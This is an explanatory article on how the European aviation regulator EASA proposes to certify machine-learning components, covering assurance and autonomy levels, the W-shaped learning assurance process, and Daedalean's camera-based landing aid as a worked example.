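# EASA's learning assurance: how Europe's aviation regulator proposes to certify machine learning

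## What DO-178C cannot show about a trained model, and what EASA has published

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) develops the EU's common safety rules for civil aviation and certifies aircraft designs. Learning assurance is its proposed method for showing that a component built by machine learning is safe enough for aviation. To make a camera system recognise runways, for example, developers give a program many labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, until the program's answers match the labels. The developers choose the pictures and the procedure but not the weights. Aviation's software standards, however, assume that someone wrote every part of a program for a stated reason.

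### How engineers gain confidence in conventional software

Those standards belong to a method called development assurance, which engineers usually draw as a V. The V starts at the top left with what the aircraft must do. Engineers work down the left arm, breaking this into requirements for each system and then for each item of software or hardware, until they reach the code at the bottom. They then work up the right arm, putting the pieces together and testing each one against the requirements at the same height on the left.

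DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, governs the software part of the V. The American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011. Developers who follow it write high-level requirements for the software and refine them into low-level ones, detailed enough to code from. They trace every requirement to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. They then run tests written from the requirements and measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests executed. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

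The system safety assessment assigns each item an assurance level based on the worst effect of a failure, and that level determines which objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the developer must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives (with independent checking) | Structural coverage | Rate set for such failures of aircraft systems, per flight hour |
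|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 (30) | Every statement and decision, and each condition shown to affect its decision | below 10⁻⁹ |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people, large loss of safety margin | 69 (18) | Every statement and decision | below 10⁻⁷ |
| C | Major: significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 62 (5) | Every statement | below 10⁻⁵ |
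| D | Minor: slight loss of safety margin or more work for the crew | 26 (2) | None | below 10⁻³ |

A fifth level, E, covers software whose failure has no effect on safety, and carries no objectives.

The rates in the last column come from the rules for aircraft systems, chiefly the certification specification CS 25.1309 for large aeroplanes. The International Federation of Airworthiness describes the principle as an inverse relation between an event's probability and the severity of its effect. It takes the figure of 10⁻³ for minor failures from EASA's special condition for vertical take-off aircraft. Regulators derived the figure of 10⁻⁹ by allowing one catastrophic accident caused by aircraft systems per ten million flight hours and dividing that allowance equally among roughly a hundred possible failure conditions.

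Engineers do not calculate a failure rate for software. They can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a programming error is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever certain inputs occur. They use an assurance level instead, and the worse the possible failure, the more work they must do to find errors beforehand.

### A small network that passes its coverage tests and is wrong

Suppose a warning function has a single requirement: warn the crew if the aircraft, at its present rate of descent, would reach the ground within a minute. Let h be the height in hundreds of feet and d the rate of descent in hundreds of feet per minute. A warning is due whenever d is greater than h. A neural network with two intermediate units can compute this:

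- u = max(0, a₁h + a₂d + a₃)
- v = max(0, b₁h + b₂d + b₃)
- y = c₁u + c₂v + c₃, with a warning if y is above zero

The network has nine weights. With a = (−1, 1, 0), b = (1, −1, 0) and c = (1, −1, 0), the output y equals d − h, and the function is correct. If training had instead ended with −1.5 and 1.5 as the two weights on height, the code would be identical, but y would equal d − 1.5h.

| Test | Time to the ground | Correct weights | Faulty weights |
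|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ft, descending at 2,000 ft/min | 30 seconds | y = 10, warning | y = 5, warning |
| 2,000 ft, descending at 1,000 ft/min | 2 minutes | y = −10, no warning | y = −20, no warning |
| 1,000 ft, descending at 1,200 ft/min | 50 seconds | y = 2, warning | y = −3, no warning |

The first two tests execute every line and together produce both outcomes of every comparison in the program. That is full structural coverage even by the Level A criterion, yet the faulty network passes both tests. Only the third test exposes the fault, and the coverage figures would give no one a reason to run it. Unexecuted code is a good sign of untested behaviour in conventional software, where a different behaviour usually has its own branch, but not in a network, where the same few lines produce all the behaviour.

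Traceability fails in a different way. The lines of code that multiply, add and compare trace easily to a requirement to "compute a network of this shape", but the requirement about the ground doesn't trace to any particular weight. If the three a weights are multiplied by ten and c₁ is divided by ten, the output stays the same for every input, so the requirement cannot determine any one weight's value. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) also locates the gap in the certification process at the mapping of code to requirements.

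The example understates what DO-178C's tests can catch. They come from requirements, so a competent tester would try values close to d = h and find the fault within minutes. The tester can do this only because the requirement states the boundary as a formula. Nobody can write down which of all possible camera images contain a runway, which is why developers turn to machine learning. For such a function, the evidence has to come from the data and the training, and above all from performance on data the model has not seen.

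### What EASA replaces and what it keeps

EASA (2020) made this case in its first *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*. A learned component's behaviour comes from its training data and the learning process, so its link to higher-level requirements is harder to maintain, and incomplete or incorrect data can distort what the model does. Small changes in the input, even imperceptible ones, can alter the output. EASA also noted the lack of coverage analyses for such models and suggested that formal methods, which prove properties of a program mathematically, might compensate. It judged models that keep learning in service to be incompatible with current certification processes.

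EASA's list does not include non-determinism, though people often cite it. A network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, but its output for a new input is hard to predict, so EASA prefers the term unpredictability. The industry uses the terms more loosely. On the page for its AI working group, *WG-114*, EUROCAE attributes "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" to AI systems.

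EASA's position has softened since 2020. In its first roadmap, EASA held that existing methods "cannot" address the design layers that rely on learning, and called for a brand new paradigm. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, says these layers "need significant adaptations or changes" to those methods, and treats learning assurance as an extension of development assurance. It defines learning assurance as all planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, so that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance. The actions must also give adequate confidence that the component generalises well enough to new data and is robust enough against disturbed or unusual inputs.

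EASA keeps much of the existing development method. Its W-shaped process adds data management, training and verification of the trained model to the usual V-shaped process, and a dotted line in EASA's diagram separates the conventional steps from the new ones. Conventional software and hardware in the same system go through an ordinary V-shaped process in parallel. The system-level standard, ED-79B/ARP4754B, still covers the validation of requirements at the start and their verification at the end.

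The conventional standards also apply below the line once training is over and engineers turn the model into software for the aircraft's computer. EASA points to AMC 20-115D for that step, the document through which it accepts DO-178C, with possible additions on matters such as memory management. The similar document for hardware, AMC 20-152A, does not account for the specific features of graphics processors, and EASA expects to need new guidance for them. The warning function's code still needs its full DO-178C case, and learning assurance deals with the nine weights. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) describes this division as confirmed, whereas the first roadmap had only anticipated it.

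Some engineers think the existing standards can do more to certify machine learning, at least in low-criticality systems. At Level D, DO-178C drops structural coverage and the checks on low-level requirements, the demands that fit a neural network worst. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that developers can meet the Level D objectives with a machine-learning workflow, despite its "major incompatibilities" with traditional software development.

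This argument conflicts with EASA's view less than it seems to. The disagreement is over whether the Level D objectives are enough, since a network can pass every test written from its high-level requirements and still go wrong between the tested points. EASA wants evidence about data and learning even at Level D, but with looser requirements. For example, it might let a low-criticality project share some data between training and testing. Both sides accept starting at the lowest level, and EASA will at first consider nothing above Level C. The argument for Level D does not extend to Level C, where DO-178C also requires low-level requirements and statement coverage.

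### EASA's documents and their legal standing

None of the documents that EASA has published on learning assurance is binding in itself. The first roadmap, of February 2020, is a plan, which EASA offered as a basis for discussion. It set out four "building blocks" of trustworthy AI:

- **Trustworthiness analysis** characterises the application and assesses its safety, security and ethics. EASA requires it in full for every application, and adjusts the depth of the other three to the risk.
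- **Learning assurance** covers data, training and verification.
- **Explainability** concerns what people can find out about how a model reached its output.
- **Safety risk mitigation** deals with whatever risk remains when nobody can fully understand the model, for instance by monitoring its output and switching to a conventional backup.

In 2023 EASA widened the second block into "AI assurance", which also covers data recording and explanations for developers and accident investigators. The third block became "human factors for AI" and includes explanations for pilots and controllers. Learning assurance is therefore only part of the second block, and a complete case also needs the rest of that block and the other blocks.

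The W-shaped process comes from two joint projects with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing autonomous flight control software. The first ended in March 2020 with a 104-page public report built around a camera-based landing aid. EASA called it a first major step in defining learning assurance, but acknowledged that it rested on certain assumptions and a single use case. The second project, which AIN's *Joint Machine Learning and Neural Network Study Support EASA Guidance* (May 2021) reported, used a system for spotting other aircraft and covered implementation on real hardware, explainability and safety assessment. Applicants can learn from both reports but cannot rely on them. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a reissue of the second report, states that it is not binding advice and creates no expectations about any future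 certification. Daedalean also had its own products to certify, which gave it practical knowledge but also an interest in a process that those products could pass.

EASA has published its guidance as concept papers, which contain objectives and, where EASA can already name them, "anticipated" means of compliance. EASA held a public consultation from April to June 2021 on a draft for Level 1 applications, which assist a human, and published Issue 01, *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, that December. Issue 02, published in March 2024, added Level 2, in which human and system work as a team. EASA offers Issue 01 as an aid to applicants until formal rules exist, and in both issues it disclaims any warranty that following the paper will lead to approval.

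A concept paper can still become binding within a single project. EASA considers that CS 25.1309 remains valid for systems with machine learning but lacks means of compliance suited to them. It can fill the gap with a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a novel feature that existing specifications do not cover, or with a Certification Review Item, which records how a project is to settle a particular issue. By May 2023, EASA was already applying the concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. The text that EASA writes into a project therefore matters more to someone preparing a case than the concept paper's general status.

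### From guidance to rules: the AI Act and the industry standard

Roadmap 2.0, published in May 2023, is also a plan. It extended EASA's programme beyond machine learning and set out two steps towards formal rules, first a general framework for all of aviation and then changes to the rules of each domain. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and gave the work a legal basis. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

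These requirements will apply to aircraft manufacturers through aviation rules, not directly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI systems that serve as safety components. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this rulemaking task, names Issue 02 as the technical basis and has seventeen entries in its list of regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend.

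The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, dated 10 November 2025, in which EASA proposes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness to address the high-risk requirements of the AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the consultation was to last three months, and a second proposal would follow in 2026 to incorporate the framework into each domain's rules. Such a notice is not binding until the authorities adopt its content.

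EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper on 3 June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3 (advanced automation in which the human may be remote or absent), reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from coded rules and knowledge). It is the last concept paper that Roadmap 2.0 provides for. The programme is about two years behind the first roadmap, which promised Level 2 guidance for 2022 and Level 3 guidance for 2024.

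EASA had still not completed the next steps in September 2026, when it listed its recent work on AI in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). The paper lists NPA 2025-07 as a proposal, seven months after its consultation was due to close, and Issue 03 as a proposed issue, and it mentions no second NPA. Issue 02 was thus still the latest concept paper in final form.

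Industry is writing the detailed standard that the rules will need, as it did with DO-178C. A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE International has been working since 2019 on a document about developing and assuring aeronautical systems that use machine learning, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA expects its future acceptable means of compliance to refer to such industry standards and add to them where necessary. If EASA accepts ED-324, applicants will have a recognised way to meet objectives for which the concept papers offer only anticipated means of compliance.

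The standard, ED-324, is late too. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, when the target for publication was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). In late October 2026 EUROCAE still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. Companion reports with supporting information, use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

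## Deciding whether EASA will consider an application

Before starting on learning assurance, an applicant has to determine the system's AI level, which reflects how much authority it will have, and its assurance level, which reflects how severe the effects of its failure could be. For now, EASA will consider machine learning only at the lower assurance levels, so it can reject a project before looking at any training data.

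### AI levels: who decides, who acts and who can override

EASA based its AI levels on a model that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000. The model divides a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. The AI level rises as the system takes on more of these functions and as the end user, such as a pilot or controller, has less power to step in.

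| AI level | Who decides | Who acts | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | The human, with information that the system gathers or analyses | The human | The human has full authority |
| 1B, human assistance | The human, with options that the system suggests | The human | The human has full authority |
| 2A, cooperation | The human, or the system under the human's direction | The system | The human can check every decision and stop every action |
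| 2B, collaboration | Human and system share the decisions | Human and system share the tasks | The human can stop every action but has only partial authority |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | The system | The system | The human, for selected decisions and actions, after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | The system | The system | Nobody |

At Level 2A, the designers fix the division of tasks in advance. EASA's example is a system that continues an automatic landing at decision height while the pilot remains free to go around. At Level 2B, the human and the system reassign tasks as the situation changes. EASA illustrates this with Proxima, an imaginary virtual co-pilot for single-pilot airliners, because in 2024 it knew of no compelling Level 2 example outside research.

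The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to this kind of sharing. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, it warns against rules that could be read as giving AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical contexts. Under EASA's definitions, the objection applies from Level 2B upwards, because the pilot keeps full authority at Level 2A.

EASA has changed its definitions of the levels. In Issue 01, it had a single Level 2 and distinguished 3A from 3B by whether a human could override the system. In Issue 02, 3B means that no end user takes part in the operation. In September 2026, EASA also listed a Level 0, which is not in Issue 02, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with an end user and without any link to a decision.

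Applicants classify the whole AI-based system by the high-level tasks it shares with its end users. EASA warns them against dividing the system into small functions, because a minor function that nobody is meant to supervise could make the classification too high. If several levels apply, the highest one counts, and applicants should assume the higher level when in doubt. The classification stays the same throughout a flight, even if the crew switches off some of the automation.

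### The limits on assurance levels

A system with little authority can still be dangerous. The camera-based landing aid that EASA studied with Daedalean is classed as Level 1A because it only displays guidance, but EASA assumes it could contribute to a hazardous failure. Such failures normally require Level B, which is above EASA's initial limit.

The limit applies to every item in the AI/ML constituent, a bounded group of hardware and software items that contains the model and its pre- and post-processing. A conventional pre-processing item at Level B would therefore rule out the constituent, just as a network at that level would. The table shows what EASA will consider under Issue 02. IDAL is the scale for aircraft items, SWAL is the scale for air traffic software, and AL comes from ED-109A, a standard for software in ground systems. Each row lists levels that EASA treats as equivalent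 when it adjusts its objectives.

| Aircraft | Air traffic | Ground systems | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAL A | SWAL 1 | AL 1 | No | No |
| IDAL B | – | AL 2 | No | No |
| IDAL C | SWAL 2 | AL 3 | IDAL C only | No |
| – | SWAL 3 | AL 4 | Yes | No |
| IDAL D | SWAL 4 | AL 5 | Yes | Yes |

Supervised learning trains a model on labelled examples, such as the runway pictures, while unsupervised learning trains it to find structure in unlabelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning to a later issue, and Issue 02 covers only models that stay frozen after approval.

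The third row shows that the limit is stricter on the ground than in the air. EASA will consider a supervised model at IDAL C but not at SWAL 2 or AL 3, although it puts all three levels in the same column of its table of objectives. A model that qualifies for use in the cockpit may therefore not qualify for use in a control centre.

EASA says it set these limits because it has little operational experience with its own guidance and cannot yet name a means of compliance for several demanding objectives at the highest levels. Its example is the objective to provide generalisation bounds, which are quantified limits on how far performance may fall on new data. Methods for unsupervised learning are even less mature. These reasons concern what EASA can currently judge and are not a finding that learned components are unsafe at Level B. EASA promises to revisit the limits as it gains experience.

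EASA also does not let applicants lower the assurance level of any item inside the constituent. Engineers can do this in conventional systems when the architecture provides protection. For instance, if a hazardous failure requires errors in two independent items, they may be able to develop both to Level C instead of one to Level B. Without EASA's rule, an applicant could bring a Level B network within the limit by placing an independent check beside it in the same constituent.

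The rule is worded for items inside the constituent, so an applicant who wants credit for a conventional monitor outside it should settle that with EASA early. EASA accepts monitors and backup systems as a remedy for gaps in learning assurance or explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment.

### Whether the limits have moved since 2021

For supervised learning, the thresholds did not change between Issue 01 and Issue 02. In 2021, EASA said it "anticipates a limitation" at these levels because of the current state of knowledge about the technology. By 2024, it stated outright what it would accept and gave experience and missing means of compliance as its reasons instead. Issue 01 covered only supervised learning, and Issue 02 made a small extension by adding an entry for unsupervised learning at the lowest level.

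NPA 2025-07, the proposal for formal rules, keeps the principle. EASA told Halldale that the framework sets boundaries by "initially limiting the criticality level of AI systems" and by preventing continuous learning in safety-related ones. Developers would instead retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled change. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the proposal is meant to prepare for requirements on AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2).

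The wider scope of Proposed Issue 03 does not by itself raise the permitted assurance level. EASA mentions no change to the limits in its announcement. Until EASA finalizes the text, applicants planning a Level B item have no published commitment to rely on, and those planning a Level C item should check the proposed section on criticality.

SAE International and EUROCAE say the draft industry standard, ED-324, dictates "an incremental and cautious approach" to integrating machine learning into systems. This general principle sets no threshold, so it cannot replace EASA's table.

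### How the two levels change the work

Issue 02 contains 130 objectives across the four building blocks, including 63 for AI assurance and 44 for human factors. No project has to meet them all in full, because EASA adjusts the list according to both levels.

The AI level determines which objectives apply. Some apply from Level 1A upwards, while others start at 1B, 2A or 2B. The assurance level determines how strictly the applicant must meet each objective. At the strictest level, the applicant must meet it and have this independently checked, as for some DO-178C objectives. Below that, the applicant must still meet the objective, but no independent check is required. At the lowest level, EASA lets the applicant decide whether to meet it.

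Moving from Level 1B to 2B adds objectives, while moving from IDAL D to C makes existing ones stricter. Several of the human-factors objectives concern communication between human and system, which EASA considers essential to collaboration at Level 2B. Seven other objectives apply only if the system uses spoken natural language, and three apply only if it reuses an existing model. EASA has an additional scale for the three information-security objectives in domains that assign security assurance levels.

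EASA also considers additional safety risk mitigation, such as a backup, more likely to be needed at higher AI levels and when the constituent is more involved in critical functions.

In its September 2026 paper, EASA proposes separate criteria for software tools that an approved organisation uses in its own work. Under the proposal, a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool in proportion to the risk.

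### Example: suggesting a radio frequency to the pilot

One of EASA's use cases is a system that listens to air traffic controllers, recognises any radio frequency they mention and suggests it to the pilot. The pilot checks the suggestion before the radio is tuned. EASA expects the system to reduce workload and to help when the audio is poor.

The end user is the pilot, and the shared task is changing frequency. The system acquires information by receiving the radio call and analyses it by recognising the speech. Those functions alone would make it Level 1A. EASA assigns it Level 1B because it also supports a decision by proposing a choice that the pilot can accept or amend.

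The classification is less certain if the avionics tune the radio automatically once the pilot accepts. EASA mentions this variant under the same 1B heading and says only that it needs a different level of assessment. A note in its general guidance says that automatic action can occur at Level 1 and does not affect the classification, but the description of Level 2A includes systems that carry out a decision the human has made. An applicant who follows the rule for doubtful cases would plan for 2A, or could avoid the problem by leaving the tuning to the pilot.

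EASA gives no assurance level for this system, so the levels here are assumed for illustration. If a wrong frequency only meant that the pilot reached nobody and had to ask again, the failure would be minor and the item would be IDAL D. But EASA warns of complacency and over-reliance. If the safety assessment found that pilots would accept wrong suggestions in busy airspace and lose contact at a bad moment, the failure could be major and the item could be IDAL C.

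EASA could consider a supervised model in either case. It could consider an unsupervised model only at IDAL D, which could affect a speech recogniser that learned partly from unlabelled recordings. EASA acknowledges that the distinction between the two kinds of learning is not clear-cut, so the applicant would need to agree the category with EASA first.

### Example: Boeing's automatic taxiing system

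Boeing is researching a system that taxis an airliner between runway and gate, and EASA is studying it with Boeing under an innovation partnership contract. The system receives the taxi clearance by radio, reads it back to ground control and plans a route. After the crew confirms the route and activates the system, it operates the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. It detects obstacles with lidar, a laser-based sensor, and stops, follows them or goes around them. The crew monitors the system and can take over at any time.

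The system moves the aircraft, which rules out Level 1. The choice between 2A and 2B is harder. The division of tasks is fixed in advance and the crew can override the driving, both of which fit 2A. But the system reads the clearance back without waiting for the crew's approval. According to the use case, this gives the crew only partial authority, which is characteristic of 2B. The use case still classifies the system as 2A, on the ground that a system belongs to the level it "most closely aligns with".

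That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the rules in the same document, which assign the highest level that applies and, in case of doubt, the higher one. A better argument for 2A is that the readback is a small part of the shared task of taxiing, and EASA tells applicants not to base the classification on small parts of a task. The crew can also correct the exchange with ground control and must confirm the route before the aircraft moves. Even so, an applicant should not treat this use case as a precedent. Requiring the crew to approve each readback would remove the difficulty.

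For aircraft certification, EASA expects no change to the regulatory framework at Levels 1A to 2A. Level 2B will require new guidance and possibly changes to the certification specifications, so applicants at that level could wait longer.

The use case gives no assurance level either, so the levels here are also assumed for illustration. Suppose the worst credible result of a missed obstacle were a low-speed collision with minor injuries, because the crew would brake in time to prevent anything worse. The failure would be major and the item would be IDAL C, which is within the limit for supervised learning. If a network misinterpreted a clearance and the aircraft entered a runway in use, a collision could be catastrophic. That would put the item at IDAL A, and EASA would not consider it. To argue for a lower severity, Boeing would have to show that pilots who are only monitoring would notice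 and react in time.

### Approvals by late 2026

EASA's September 2026 paper on its AI work mentions no approved machine-learning product, which leaves applicants without a named precedent. It describes assistance for aircrew and controllers as an area that people are already exploring. EASA wrote the paper to explain its approach to other authorities, not to list approvals, so the omission doesn't prove that there are none.

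Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no approvals at AI Level 2 or 3A before 2035, and expects Level 3B in 2050. On that timetable, the frequency suggestion could enter service years before automatic taxiing, even if both were at IDAL C.

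## Carrying out the W-shaped process

An applicant whose system falls within EASA's limits can begin the W-shaped process. The W has two dips because developers build the model twice, first on powerful computers on the ground and then for the aircraft's hardware. The first downward stroke runs from requirements through data to training, and the middle peak is verification of the trained model. The second downward stroke leads to implementation. The final upward stroke runs from verification of the inference model to closing checks on data and requirements. The inference model is the trained model as it runs on the aircraft's hardware. Conventional methods still cover the two ends of the W and the coding of the inference model.

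One of EASA's worked examples is Daedalean's camera-based landing aid. Most of the published detail comes from a project Daedalean carried out with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from September 2020 to September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company applied each step. The FAA released the report on 23 May 2022, according to AVweb (2022).

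The aid's camera takes six 12.3-megapixel images a second. One neural network finds runways in them. A second network receives a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the chosen runway and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's geometry in the image. Conventional software combines these numbers with the runway's width, taken from a database, to work out the aircraft's position, and a filter smooths the result.

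### Planning and requirements

The applicant first writes a plan for learning assurance, which lists each objective and its proposed means of compliance. An objective with no planned evidence is the earliest problem to appear and the easiest to correct.

The requirements for the AI/ML constituent come next, covering safety, security, function, operation and interfaces. In the landing project, Daedalean sorted its sample requirements by who would have to satisfy them. A limit of 5 milliseconds per calculation went to the software engineers, who would follow DO-178C. A requirement to report the uncertainty of each estimate influenced the design of the network. The conditions in which the network must recognise a runway determined which images to collect.

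The safety requirements depend on how the aircraft uses the output. Balduzzi and colleagues rated undetected wrong guidance as major if a pilot is flying by eye in daylight, and as catastrophic if the guidance steers an aircraft with no pilot in control. EASA assumed that a failure of the advisory version would be hazardous. The same network could therefore fall inside or outside EASA's limit, depending on whether the authority accepts that the pilot would notice the error.

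Some requirements emerge only during the work on data and training. For example, a minimum image contrast may come from the camera rather than from any of the aircraft's requirements. The applicant must pass such derived requirements back to the system engineers and the safety assessment, and keep evidence of having done so.

### Defining the operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the defined range of conditions in which the constituent is designed to work. Applicants derive it from the operational domain of the whole system and add parameters that matter only to the model, such as image brightness. The landing project used these limits:

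| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the runway | 0.3 to 2 nautical miles |
| Height above ground | 100 to 2,300 feet |
| Vertical angle of the approach | 2.5° to 8° |
| Sideways deviation from the centreline | up to 5° |
| Horizontal angle between camera and runway | up to 30° |
| Pitch; roll | up to 20°; up to 30° |
| Sun | more than 5° above the horizon |
| Visibility | at least 4 km |
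| Image brightness; contrast; sharpness | 30 to 140; 25 to 95; above 4.5 |

The runway must also be hard-surfaced, marked and in the database. Ranges alone can mislead, because parameters depend on each other. Over level ground, an aircraft 2 nautical miles out on an approach angle of 2.5° to 8° is between about 540 and 1,730 feet high, so it cannot be at 2,300 feet. An applicant who planned data collection from the height range alone would look for images that the ODD excludes. EASA therefore wants experts in both the aircraft system and the model to review the ranges and how the parameters depend on each other, and to keep them consistent with the constituent's functions.

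If the model later performs badly in one part of the ODD, the applicant can collect more data for that part or narrow the ODD. Narrowing it limits where the crew can use the system, and the system then has to detect when it has left the ODD.

### Collecting, labelling and preparing the data

The applicant writes data quality requirements alongside the ODD. These cover the accuracy, resolution and format of the data, the quality of labels, the ability to trace each item to its origin, protection against corruption, and how complete, representative and independent the data sets must be. EASA takes ED-76A, a standard for aeronautical data, as the starting point.

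Daedalean gathered images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Its annotators labelled more than 200,000 by hand at about 20 seconds each, or roughly 1,100 hours in total. The company added over 30,000 computer-generated images. It kept the annotators separate from the developers, who inspected a random sample of each batch of labels. The developers could only accept or reject a whole batch, because correcting just the errors they found in the sample would leave similar errors in the labels they had not inspected.

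Data preparation includes harmonising formats, filling in missing values and deciding what to do with outliers. Each operation must be reproducible and traceable, since cleaning can introduce errors. Daedalean stored every file with its own checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents) and the checksums of the files it was derived from. Engineers can use these to trace a trained model back to the original flight recordings and to detect changed files, whose contents no longer match their checksums.

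The applicant can find gaps in the data by dividing the ODD into boxes and counting the images in each. Daedalean divided the range of each position parameter into ten intervals, which gave 1,000 boxes, and about 700 of them contained data. Many of the empty boxes represented approaches too dangerous to fly just to collect images. The collection also lacked desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres, and had too little bad weather. The project team judged the data incomplete, as it had expected for a collection of moderate size.

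A box counts as filled even if it holds only one image. Representativeness is stricter and requires conditions to occur in the data in the same proportions as in operation. Synthetic images can fill gaps, but EASA prefers real data for the test set, with synthetic additions for cases such as flight beyond the normal envelope.

### Keeping three data sets apart

The applicant divides the data into training, validation and test sets. Developers use the training set to fit the weights and the validation set to compare candidate models. Because they keep choosing models that do well on the validation set, its results gradually become too favourable. They cannot access the test set until verification.

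Giving each set different images is not enough, because at six images a second neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a model could do well on a frame by remembering the one before it. In EASA's account of the landing aid, Daedalean divides the data by runway and by landing. The FAA project shows how much this division matters. The table gives errors for one of the six outputs, the distance in the image from the runway's near end to the point where its sides appear to converge. They come from an example evaluation after 275 passes through the training data.

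| Validation images | Median error, pixels | Error exceeded in 5% of images, pixels | Errors within the network's stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames from approaches used in training | 1.6 | 18.3 | 76% |
| New approaches, Buochs | 1.1 | 31.9 | 80% |
| New approaches, Florida | 1.8 | 12.9 | 63% |
| New approaches, Brno | 5.8 | 51.6 | 28% |
| Runways absent from training | 17.3 | 312.5 | 27% |

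The median error on new runways was about eleven times that on random frames. More worryingly, the last column shows that the network was far too confident on new runways, where it was least accurate. Only 27% of errors there fell within one standard deviation, compared with the 68% or so expected if its uncertainty estimates were accurate. A project that tested only on random frames would have missed both problems.

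The FAA project had no annotated test set. The system was still in design, and a suitable set would have taken too much time and money, so the team used validation data instead. A real applicant could not do this, because those images had already influenced the choice of model.

### Choosing and training the model

Before training, the applicant records the type of model, the learning algorithm, the performance measures and their acceptable levels, the hardware and software for training, and the method of setting the initial weights. Fixing the acceptable levels first stops developers from adjusting them to suit the result.

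Daedalean chose four networks of identical design to estimate the runway geometry, each trained from different random starting weights. Together they have about nine million weights, while the warning function has nine. Each network estimates the six geometric values and the uncertainty inherent in the image. Disagreement among the four indicates the uncertainty that comes from the models, provided they do not all fail in the same way.

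The record of training consists mainly of curves that show how the error changes on the training and validation sets. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate their use with four simplified runs for the network that finds runways:

1. The training error fell while the validation error rose. The network was memorising its examples.
2. The developers used a simpler network and varied the images more. Both errors fell but stayed too high, with a wide gap between them.
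3. They changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The gap narrowed, but the network missed its target and the validation error began to rise again.
4. They added more image variations and lowered the learning rate. Both errors fell together and reached the target.

The applicant must also show that training is reproducible. Developers can repeat the training on different portions of the data and check that the resulting models perform similarly. Large differences mean the result depends too heavily on a few examples or on chance.

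An applicant who buys a trained model can use the supplier's documentation as evidence for several training objectives, but still has to carry out the rest of the W-shaped process. This includes defining the ODD, building a test set, checking that the model suits the new task and deactivating functions that the system does not use.

### Verifying the trained model

At the middle peak, the applicant runs the finished model on the test set and reports its performance for use in the safety assessment. Other tests are based on the requirements, and the applicant must show that these tests cover every requirement. The applicant also examines whether the model stays stable under small disturbances such as sensor noise, and how it behaves in adverse conditions.

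An average can hide the errors that matter most, so Daedalean examined the images with the largest errors. Some showed runways so distant that their sides looked parallel. Others were taken just before the aircraft reached the runway threshold, outside the ODD. A third group had incorrect human labels, so the network's correct outputs were counted as errors.

Daedalean also checked which parts of the image the network relied on. It blurred one small square at a time and measured how far the position estimate moved. The horizon and the runway's edges and corners strongly influenced the estimate, while most of the surroundings had little effect. Heavy reliance on a nearby building would have suggested that the network had learned to recognise particular airports.

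If the model fails the test, the applicant goes back to the data or the training settings. Developers who change the model in response to its test results partly fit it to the test images, so they may need a new independent test set. When the model passes, the applicant writes a full description of it, which becomes the specification for the second half of the W.

### Why a model can change on its way to the aircraft

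Training software stores a model in its own format, with functions that are useful only for learning. Engineers remove those functions, translate the model into a format the aircraft's computer can use, and often simplify the arithmetic to save time and memory. Any of these steps can change the model's output.

For example, rounding the weights can make the warning function give a false warning. Suppose training had ended with weights of −1.04 on height and 1.06 on rate of descent in the first unit, and the same weights with opposite signs in the second. The output is then y = 1.06d − 1.04h. If the aircraft's computer keeps only one decimal place, this becomes y = 1.1d − 1.0h. An aircraft at 1,000 feet descending at 950 feet per minute is 63 seconds from the ground, so no warning is due. The trained model correctly gives no warning, with y = −0.33, but the converted model gives y = 0.45 and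 triggers one.

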